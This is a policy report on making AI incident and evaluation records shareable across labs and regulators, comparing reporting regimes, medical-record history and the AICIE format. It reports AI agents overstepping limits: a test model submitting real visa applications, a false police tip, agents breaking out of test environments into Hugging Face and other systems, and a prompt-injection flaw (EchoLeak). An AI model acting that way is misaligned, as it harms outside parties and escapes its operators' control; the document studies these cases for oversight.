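# Making AI incident and evaluation records shareable across labs and regulators

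## The records, and why they do not travel

AI developers, the companies that deploy their systems, outside evaluators, regulators and volunteer-run databases all keep records of how AI systems behave. Some records describe events, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or an agent (an AI system that acts through tools like a browser or a code terminal) sending a message nobody asked for. Others report a model's score on a set of tasks. Few of these records are compatible. Two databases can define "incident" differently, and two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model on the same test, while the logs that would explain the difference usually stay with the company that made the model.

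AI incident and evaluation records lack interoperability, the ability of two organisations to exchange a record and use it with the same meaning. Medicine has worked on this for decades with electronic health records (EHRs), the patient records that hospitals and clinics keep in software. The American effort is the natural comparison because the US government paid for it, legislated on it repeatedly and surveyed hospitals along the way. It is a good guide to only part of the AI problem.

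### What the records contain

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Its list of harms covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Laws require companies to report a narrower range of incidents.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the report forms proposed by the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). All three organizations ask when the event happened, which system was involved, what caused it and what harm followed, but they differ on the details. The Commission asks for a product identifier and version numbers, the OECD for the system's degree of autonomy and the setting in which people used it,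 and CSET for the technical documentation. The Commission's form doesn't define its "end date" field, so one company could enter the day it fixed the software and another the day the harm stopped.

Incidents involving agents need fuller reports because the cause of a failure may lie anywhere in a long chain of steps. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for an activity log (prompts, web pages read, the model's written reasoning and its actions), the exact model and system version, and a description of each tool the agent could use. They propose including a redacted log in the report and having the developer keep the full one for investigators.

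A near miss is an event that caused no incident but came foreseeably close to one. A useful near-miss report needs most of the same fields as an incident report, plus an account of what could have happened and what prevented it. Industries with a longer safety history routinely collect such reports. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA added another category, the control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines it as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator. The definition does not require harm to an outsider. It excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by planting instructions in an email, because those count as instructed.

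The same event can count as an incident under one definition but not under another. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right. It is doubtful whether it counts under the OECD's definition, because it is hard to say who was harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts alleged near-harms as well as harms, could reasonably include it. The same 20 forms might therefore add one to a count of control incidents, nothing to a count based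 on the OECD's definition, and one to the database's count, so the totals could not be compared.

An evaluation record is a test result together with the model version, test version, settings and scoring needed to interpret it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most developed public format. Its schema, a machine-readable description of a record's fields, covers who ran the test, which model they ran and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with an explanation of what each one measures. It can also include the individual answers.

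The details of how a test was run can matter as much as the score. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evaluators ran nominally the same test on the same model, but they used different harnesses, the software that runs a test on a model and scores the answers.

### Who holds what

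| Party | Records it makes | What it has that others usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Internal incident reports, its own test results | Full logs, the model's reasoning, training and change records |
| Deployer | Service logs, customer complaints | How it configured the system, which permissions it granted |
| Outside evaluator | Evaluation records | Its test design and raw results, within the access the developer allowed |
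| Injured third party | A complaint, a police report, a story told to a journalist | First-hand knowledge of the harm |
| Regulator | Files of mandatory reports | Confidential reports from several companies |
| Public database | Entries drawn mostly from the press | Breadth across companies and countries |

The person who sees the harm most clearly is often poorly placed to identify its cause. In July 2026, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. For about two months, the police had the message and Anthropic had the means to trace it, but neither could have written a complete report.

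Delays like this may be common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly verifiable failures of AI systems and reports that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of them. An audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem instead. All five failures of evaluation itself were among these 19, and their median detection time was 720 hours, compared with 72 for the whole set. The sample is small and leans towards cases with documented harm, so the proportions will not generalise. Still, the findings are a reason to include complaints and logs in the same exchange.

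Outside evaluators have good records, but their partial access limits what those records cover. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard access levels because companies and evaluators describe evaluators' access so inconsistently. The public sees even less. In its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports with the sensitive details removed.

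Public databases have to rely on published information. The OECD's incident monitor starts from press reports because, as the OECD's *AI Incidents* explains, many other incidents never become public. Published information can also be too limited to diagnose a failure. Ezell and colleagues used public advisories to try to diagnose EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not establish whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from genuine requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway. The two defects need different repairs, and Microsoft has the logs that would show which one occurred.

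### What exchange would make possible

The oldest argument for pooling incident records is that companies repeat each other's mistakes. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database on that argument in 2018, using aviation as the model. Investigators publish what caused a plane crash, and every airline that flies the same type of aircraft can act on it. Similarly, an AI developer that learned how the visa-form failure happened could check whether its own test environments also leave a route to the live website. To do that, it needs a more detailed account of the cause than a headline gives.

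Evaluation records make it possible to check whether tests covered the failures that occurred, which aviation's accident archive alone does not allow. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), an early example, compares 336 records of agent failures with InjecAgent, a test suite for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Its authors work for a company that sells agent-security products. The registry includes failures with no attacker, which a suite made only of attacks cannot represent. A developer could get a perfect score on InjecAgent and learn nothing about failures like the one with the visa forms. The registry's records come from selected public disclosures, so they can reveal a missing kind of test but not how often that kind of failure occurs.

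A stricter check would compare predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats an evaluation as a forecast. The developer states before release how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour, then compares that with how often users encounter it. Such a check is needed because benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But an outsider can check the forecast only if the evaluation and incident records name the same model version and use the same categories of misbehaviour, and at present they rarely do either.

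### Four levels of interoperability

*Interoperability in Healthcare*, from the health information technology society HIMSS, distinguishes four levels at which an exchange can break down: foundational, structural, semantic and organizational. Plainer names for these are transport, structure, meaning and permission.

*Transport* means one system can send data securely and another can receive it. *Structure* means both agree on the format, down to the individual field. *Meaning* means both understand each field the same way. *Permission* covers the policies, law and trust that determine whether anyone may send the record. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* illustrates all four with a children's hospital in Cincinnati that exchanges records with the child welfare system. The two must be able to connect, open each other's files, define a given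 blood test identically, and settle questions of consent and privacy.

The third level is the treacherous one. A British laboratory reports blood glucose in millimoles per litre and an American one in milligrams per decilitre. A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams and a litre is ten decilitres, so the conversion factor is 18:

5.5 mmol/L × 18 ≈ 99 mg/dL

Both figures describe the same normal fasting glucose result. If the British system sends "5.5" without the unit, software that reads glucose in milligrams per decilitre will misinterpret it. The number arrives unchanged in the correct field, but the chart shows a glucose level so low that the patient would be expected to be unconscious.

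AI scores have the same weakness. Batzner and colleagues point out that 0.31 is a good score on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test that counts problems solved at the first attempt. Their schema therefore records the direction and range of every metric. Errors can be harder to notice in AI records than in medical ones. A doctor who sees a glucose of 5.5 mg/dL for a patient who is sitting up and talking will suspect the record, but nobody would suspect a score of 48.8 on MMLU, because it is believable.

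HIMSS added the permission level later than the others. A HIMSS director told Healthcare IT News (*HIMSS writes new definition of interoperability*) that it was meant to highlight the "non-technical considerations" on which exchange depends. Permission may well be the main obstacle to sharing AI incident records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that after eight years the network of companies and governments sharing incident data has not materialised as he hoped. He attributes the companies' silence mainly to legal risk, since future plaintiffs could use a candid record of harm as evidence. If he is right, a better file format alone will do little for incident reports. Evaluation records seem to face a different problem. Batzner and colleagues collected results on 22,235 models from public sources, in 31 formats. The owners had already agreed to publish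 these results, and the difficulty lay in their structure and meaning.

### What happened with American health records

In 2008 the typical American hospital kept some records on computer and some on paper. Only 9.4% had a basic electronic health record (EHR) system with clinical notes, which the federal health IT office (ONC) defined as a system with ten core functions running in at least one unit.

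In 2009, Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors through the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid to adopt and use certified electronic health record (EHR) software. Hospital adoption of basic EHRs reached 27.6% in 2011, 59.4% in 2013 and 83.8% in 2015, according to ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). In the same survey, adoption rose from 12% to 84% at general hospitals but only from 7% to 15% at psychiatric hospitals, which were not eligible for the payments. Psychiatric hospitals differ in other ways too, but the gap is hard to explain without the payments. By 2024, more than 99% of hospitals had a certified system, according to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), and the office has since stopped issuing formal reports on adoption.

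In 2015 Congress set a national objective of widespread exchange of health records through certified systems by the end of 2018. ONC measured progress by asking whether a hospital could electronically send, receive and find outside records and integrate them into its own system. According to figures EHRIntelligence compiled, the share of hospitals doing all four was 26% in 2015, 29% in 2016, 41% in 2017 and 46% in 2018. Only about a quarter did all four in 2015, even though 96% had certified software, which was already required to be capable of sharing information with other certified systems.

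The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 was meant to close that gap. It defined information blocking, roughly interfering with access to or exchange of health records, and provided for penalties. A 2020 federal rule defined the exceptions and required certified software to offer a standard web interface built on the data standard FHIR. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital interoperability by the numbers* reports that by 2023, 70% of hospitals did all four kinds of exchange at least sometimes and 43% did so routinely. Use again lagged behind exchange, with 42% of hospitals saying their clinicians used outside data at the point of care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says*.

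It is unclear how much of this the Cures Act caused, because the share of hospitals doing all four had already risen from 26% to 55% by 2019, before the rule existed. It is clearer that paying for record-keeping got records kept, and that exchange came years later. A law that only required AI developers to keep good incident files could easily produce files that go unshared for years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

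Hospitals produce millions of similar records, so a committee can decide once how to express a glucose result and hospitals can use that format every day. AI incidents vary far more. McGregor's examples include a camera system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swapping software that got past a bank's identity check. A form general enough to cover all three may record little about any of them.

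Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026, so the common claim that AI incidents are rare now needs qualifying. Many of those may prove trivial or duplicates, and serious incidents still seem to be few. Evaluation records, by contrast, are numerous and repetitive, so health IT's lessons about formats and codes should apply to them much better than to incident reports.

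When a patient changes hospitals, both the patient and the new doctor want the medical record to follow. No similar group pushes for AI incident reports to be shared. Sharing one mostly benefits other companies' future users, while the company that wrote it bears the legal risk.

The number of reporters differs as well. ONC could survey thousands of hospitals, and one that refused to share left a small hole. The detailed logs of the most capable AI systems sit with a handful of developers, so one refusal removes much of the evidence, and deleting a company's name from a report may not disguise it. (A small group does have one advantage, which is that its members can all sit in the same meeting.)

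AI systems also change faster than the vocabulary for describing them. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of technology categories drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Each revision of the categories makes old records harder to compare with new ones. Clinical vocabularies change too, but a blood glucose result from 2010 can still be interpreted the same way today.

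Finally, a health record is sensitive because of the person it describes, while an AI record can endanger strangers. Readers may be able to use a full account of a successful attack to repeat it, and they may learn some dangerous knowledge from a detailed record of a biological-weapons evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, allows developers to withhold such details and supply a third party's attestation instead. The recipient then has to trust the third party's reading of the evidence, and gets much less information than a hospital does when it receives a chart.

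## Set out who must be told what, and by when

A developer whose AI agent causes serious harm may have to report the incident to the European Union, to several American states and, if the developer has public shareholders, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of these duties are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Each authority sets its own threshold, deadline and list of questions, so a format that satisfies only one authority will give developers another form to fill in. The table lists the main regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

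| Regime and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: binding, but largely dormant | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority; the EU's AI Office for some systems | Draft form in five sections, including administrative and system data | Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other sensitive information |
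| EU AI Act, Article 55: binding | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Article 78 |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | As Article 55, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed explicitly | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As Article 55 | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response, root cause, related near misses, advice to authorities | Article 78 |
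| California, SB 53: binding | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain account, whether it involved internal use | Exempt from public-records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act: binding from early 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | DIGIT, the new state office that monitors incidents | In the bill as first passed: date, why the event qualifies, a short plain account | Confirm with DIGIT before filing |
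| White House demand, October 2026: not law | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process Emil Michael is to design | No list in the October announcements | No terms in the October announcements |

### What is binding today

Article 73's reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, roughly those that companies use for sensitive decisions such as hiring and credit, or build into products such as medical devices. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are not yet in force. Under *Article 113*, those rules start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers moved to these dates in July, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),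 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the Commission's guidance on the reporting duty as a draft.

The July regulation also changed who receives some of these reports. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. A start-up selling the same tool built on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. An exchange therefore has to route reports by who built the model and who built the product, as well as by the type of harm.

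For now, Article 55 matters more. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, and requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A signatory sends its first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final version within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission has published a form that follows the Code's list of contents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A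 developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so by other means.

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
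- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027 but allow only 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CEPA.

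No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the general-purpose laws that sometimes apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

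The White House tried to fill this gap with a demand. In October 2026, its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and similar events. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, and the practices on control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day are voluntary. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Its 120-day window for settling the government's approach therefore closes on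 12 February 2027. Until a rule follows, a developer that ignores the demand breaks no reporting law, though it risks official anger and perhaps action under older laws.

### One event, several clocks

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that an agent outside its control has caused a death. If the agent still endangers people, California requires a report within 24 hours, by Tuesday morning. New York and Illinois require one by Thursday, and signatories of the EU Code have until 11 February. California's ordinary deadline is 16 February.

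These dates assume that every deadline is counted from the same moment, but the starting points may differ. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. The EU Code counts from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which can be weeks later if the harm first appears on somebody else's servers. The SEC's four days begin only when the company has decided that the event is material. A single "incident date" therefore can't show whether anyone reported on time, so a record needs separate times for the event, its discovery, the discovery that the model was involved, and the decision that the event was reportable.

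### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case is useful to run through the table because the regimes differed on who had to be told what, and by when.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. That is consistent with the wording of SB 53, since no deaths or injuries were reported. New York's law was not yet in force, and the breach probably would not have met its threshold either. The White House demand plainly covers such an event but came three months later. Article 73 did not apply because no high-risk system was involved, but OpenAI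 did notify the AI Office in Brussels.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Lawfare, 2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be.

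OpenAI's other incidents give that worry some support. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made that incident public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents did harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That seems a fair guess, and such a reading may be permissible.

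The Act exempts research activities, and the Hugging Face breach happened during one. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such events. *Recital 115* describes the duty as covering serious incidents that result from a model's development as well as its use, although recitals guide interpretation and do not themselves create duties. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. This matters for incident records because Anthropic and Google have also disclosed that models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

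The Commission may soon test these arguments. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly sales, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their breaches. Fischer and Presta called this an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson has since said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

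A developer designing a reporting process shouldn't wait for the legal definitions to be settled. It can store the facts each definition depends on (injuries, property damage, effects on infrastructure or rights, and whether the event was a test) and apply whichever interpretation prevails. If it stores only its conclusion, "not reportable", it will have to reconstruct the facts when the interpretation changes.

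### Telling the government a month late

In Australia the main problem was timing. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. That is about ten times as long as New York allows. When OpenAI did report the breach, it wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

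None of the regimes in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation its agent has broken into. State data-breach laws help only when certain personal data leaks, and most of the known rogue-agent attacks exposed no such data. This looks like the most serious omission in the current rules, because the victim is the one who can change passwords and look for further damage. A shared format could include a field for who has been notified and when, but it would not oblige developers to notify victims.

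OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. In Europe, Article 73 already permits an incomplete first report, and the Code of Practice expects several versions. A format that rejects a report until every field is full would push companies towards the delay that OpenAI apologised for. Most fields should therefore accept "not yet known", and a later version should update the earlier one without erasing it. The exchange also needs an up-to-date list of contacts, which would have kept the Medicare notice out of a public inbox.

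### What GovAI would change

Most of GovAI's seven recommendations would change what a record contains. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach would then be reportable as a test incident whether or not it injured anyone.

GovAI also recommends a more reliable way to establish whose agent did something, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The RubyGems dispute illustrates the need for both. Outsiders made claims about what the agents attempted that OpenAI could not confirm, and logs are needed to settle the question.

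GovAI also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law does not currently require. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check that they had made the changes, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. GovAI's remaining proposal is to pilot safe harbours, legal promises that protect those who report early and candidly from certain penalties.

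The proposals on follow-up and shared lessons are probably the most important for an exchange. A regulator can receive a complete report under SB 53 or Article 55 and do nothing further with it, and GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

### The case for narrow thresholds

Wider duties make compliance harder. EU lawmakers conceded in the July regulation that complying with the AI Act had proved a heavier burden than they expected. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the draft Article 73 form as extensive and the deadlines as short, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large developer can pay staff to be on call for this, but a small company with one lawyer may be unable to investigate a failure and complete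 the form at the same time.

Volume is a problem for the recipient too, since tens of thousands of security incidents were already under investigation in September. If an office received 20,000 reports in a month and spent half an hour on each, it would need 10,000 working hours, or about 63 full-time people, before anyone investigated anything. The real figures could differ widely, but a serious report could easily sit unread. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accordingly stresses getting actionable information to the right recipients in time.

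Penalties can add to the backlog of reports. If a company faces a large fine for failing to report a serious event and no penalty for reporting a trivial one, its lawyers will advise it to report everything. The Commission tries to limit this in its draft guidance. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that rights infringements are reportable only if they interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, for example when a credit-scoring system excludes people from certain districts. The guidance also describes how the Act limits duplicate reports under different EU laws, to avoid "reporting fatigue".

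These are good arguments for having a threshold, but not for the current American one. Fischer and Presta found that no agent breakout so far had clearly met the state definition, even though agents from three leading developers broke into outside systems in one summer. A rule that produces no reports of these events avoids noise, but nobody learns anything from it. The threshold is high, but the bigger problem is that it depends mostly on injury, which can be a matter of luck. The same defect may lead one agent to break into a software company and another to break into a hospital, where someone is more likely to be hurt.

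Thresholds based on the developer's size or the computing power used in training leave other gaps. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such thresholds in New York's law cannot account for the risks of agents, which also depend on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see incidents. They also think the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, which cheaper reporting infrastructure could partly offset.

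One workable compromise is to require reports on a narrow set of incidents, with short deadlines, and to provide a broader voluntary channel for near misses and minor events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Reporting should be mandatory for serious unauthorised access by an agent, even when nobody is hurt. This would add few reports compared with a duty to report every anomaly, and it would have covered the Hugging Face breach without an argument over definitions.

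### The fields that overlap

The regimes share few fields. The comparison below includes the SEC's rule because a publicly traded AI developer may have to comply with it for the same event. It omits the White House demand, which had no list of required fields.

| Field | Who requires it |
|---|---|
| When it happened | All: Article 73 form, EU Code, California, New York, SEC |
| What happened | All |
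| Why the event qualifies | California and New York ask outright; in the EU the type of harm also decides the deadline |
| Model or system involved, cause, harm | Article 73 form and EU Code |
| Product identifier | Article 73 form only |
| Related near misses, advice to authorities | EU Code only |
| Whether it arose from internal use | California only |
| Likely effect on the company's finances | SEC only |

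A format limited to the shared fields would hold little more than a date and a paragraph of prose. That might be enough for California, but the AI Office would have to ask for almost everything else. It makes more sense to start from the EU Code's list, which is the longest, and add the product identifier, California's internal-use question and the separate timestamps that the deadlines require. The financial estimate can stay in the company's SEC filing, because other developers don't need it. Software could then produce each authority's form from one stored record, and Michael's team could adopt the same list instead of writing its own.

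## Write the incident record

Two companies can fill in the same fields and still produce records that nobody can compare. One may write "August" where the other gives a time to the minute, or use "hazard" for an event that the other would call an incident. The record's designer has to decide which fields are compulsory, which take values from a code list, how to write dates and severity, and how to correct a report after sending it. The OECD and the standards body ETSI have already made most of these decisions in a published format, AICIE, which is the obvious starting point but needs many fixes.

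### Which fields to require

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD chose the 29 criteria in its framework. The OECD collected 88 candidates from the AI Incident Database and three of its own sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the incident monitor and a portal for product recalls. It kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 to cover other information it considered essential, such as who is submitting the report and how much harm occurred.

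The cuts kept nine of the 14 candidates that identify and describe the event, but only four of the 25 about training data and the model. The result suits a policymaker who wants to count incidents by country, industry and type of harm, as the OECD intended. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why a system failed. Perset and colleagues accept that some authorities may want to ask companies with privileged access for more information about causes.

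Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relationship to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the system's name are optional. That is defensible for a public form, because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report and a member of the public may know neither. It is a poor choice for an exchange between laboratories, because they could not match a record without those details to a test result or to another report of the same event. The OECD lets others make more criteria mandatory.

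ETSI did not use that freedom. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines its AICIE common container, which has the OECD's 29 fields and one for the version of the specification. Only the version number and the seven fields the OECD requires are mandatory. A record can therefore conform to AICIE without showing when the incident happened or which model was involved, even though California, New York, the SEC and both EU regimes all call for a date.

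### Code lists and free text

AICIE prints 14 lists of values, and all but the list of AI principles also accept free-form text. Allowing some free text is sensible in a young field, because people have to give false answers when nothing on a closed list fits. But if one company picks "interaction support/chatbots" and another types "conversational assistant", software will count them as two kinds of task.

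Most of the values also lack definitions. ETSI lists "direct cause" and "contributing factor" without explaining how they differ. The same list has a single value for "overreliance and intentional misuse", which puts a user who trusted a chatbot too much in the same category as one who deliberately misused it.

ETSI's table omits some values from the OECD's. The OECD's list of AI tasks includes "content generation", but AICIE's does not, so a company reporting a failure of a text or image generator has to type the task in. The OECD's list for measuring harm includes the number of people or groups affected. AICIE replaced that value with the word "quantification", so the record has no obvious place for the number.

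The bigger problem is that both of ETSI's printed schemas are invalid JSON, a common text format for structured data, so a standard parser will reject them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) covers a decentralised directory of incident resources. In its schema, the field for the type of resource lacks a comma and a closing brace. The schema for the incident record in Part 2 lacks several commas between values, and two of its values have no closing quotation mark. Both schemas also have "tbd" where a web address should be, which suggests that nobody ran them through a validator before publication.

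A programmer could fix the punctuation in an afternoon. The harder problem is that the Part 2 schema contradicts the specification's own text:

- The text allows free-form values in 13 lists. The schema allows none.
- The text often allows several values at once, for example for an incident that caused both physical and psychological harm. The schema allows one.
- The text requires the submitter's name and email address. The schema accepts only one of six affiliations, such as "AI system user", and leaves no room for a name.

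If two companies each corrected the schema, one to match the text and the other to match the lists, they could end up rejecting each other's records. An exchange that wants to use AICIE should publish its own corrected schema and have every participant use it.

### The visa forms, field by field

An Anthropic test model filed visa applications on a live State Department site, and the incident is a fair test of the format because it was real, moderately complicated and not obviously harmful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August, and reports that Anthropic told US officials in early October. Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

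The table below shows how Anthropic might complete an AICIE record from these facts. Asterisks mark required fields.

| AICIE field | Entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Version* | 1.0.0 | The schema has 1.0.1 |
| Title* | Test model filed visa applications on a live government site | None |
| Description* | The practice form failed to load; the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications | The count is available only as prose |
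| System's relationship to incident* | Direct cause | The test set-up also contributed |
| Submitter* | Anthropic, AI developer | The schema has no room for the name |
| Date first occurred | May 2026 | The format needs a day, and has no end date |
| Country | United States | None |
| Supporting material* | Link to Anthropic's October report | The report does not name the department |
| Product and version | Claude, with the exact version from Anthropic's logs | Optional free text |
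| Developer | Anthropic | None |
| Severity* | Hazard | No value for a near miss |
| Type of harm* | "None", as free text | No listed value for an event without harm |
| Measure of harm | Blank | None |
| Unintended or wrongful use | No | Nobody misused the model |
| Parties affected | Government | None |
| Human rights; critical infrastructure | No significant effect | None |
| AI principles affected | Safety, robustness | A matter of opinion |
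| Industry | Research; public administration | No way to show which was the developer's |
| Business function | Research and development | None |
| Breadth of deployment | Pilot project | The model was under test, not deployed |
| Link to training data | Not established | The flag is only true or false |
| Link to the model | Yes: it went looking for the live form | None |
| Usage rights | Blank | Irrelevant here |
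| Several AI systems involved | No | None |
| AI task | "Filling in web forms", as free text | No listed value for an agent using a browser |
| Autonomy | High, with no human in the loop | None |
| Action taken | Prevention | One word for a change of policy |
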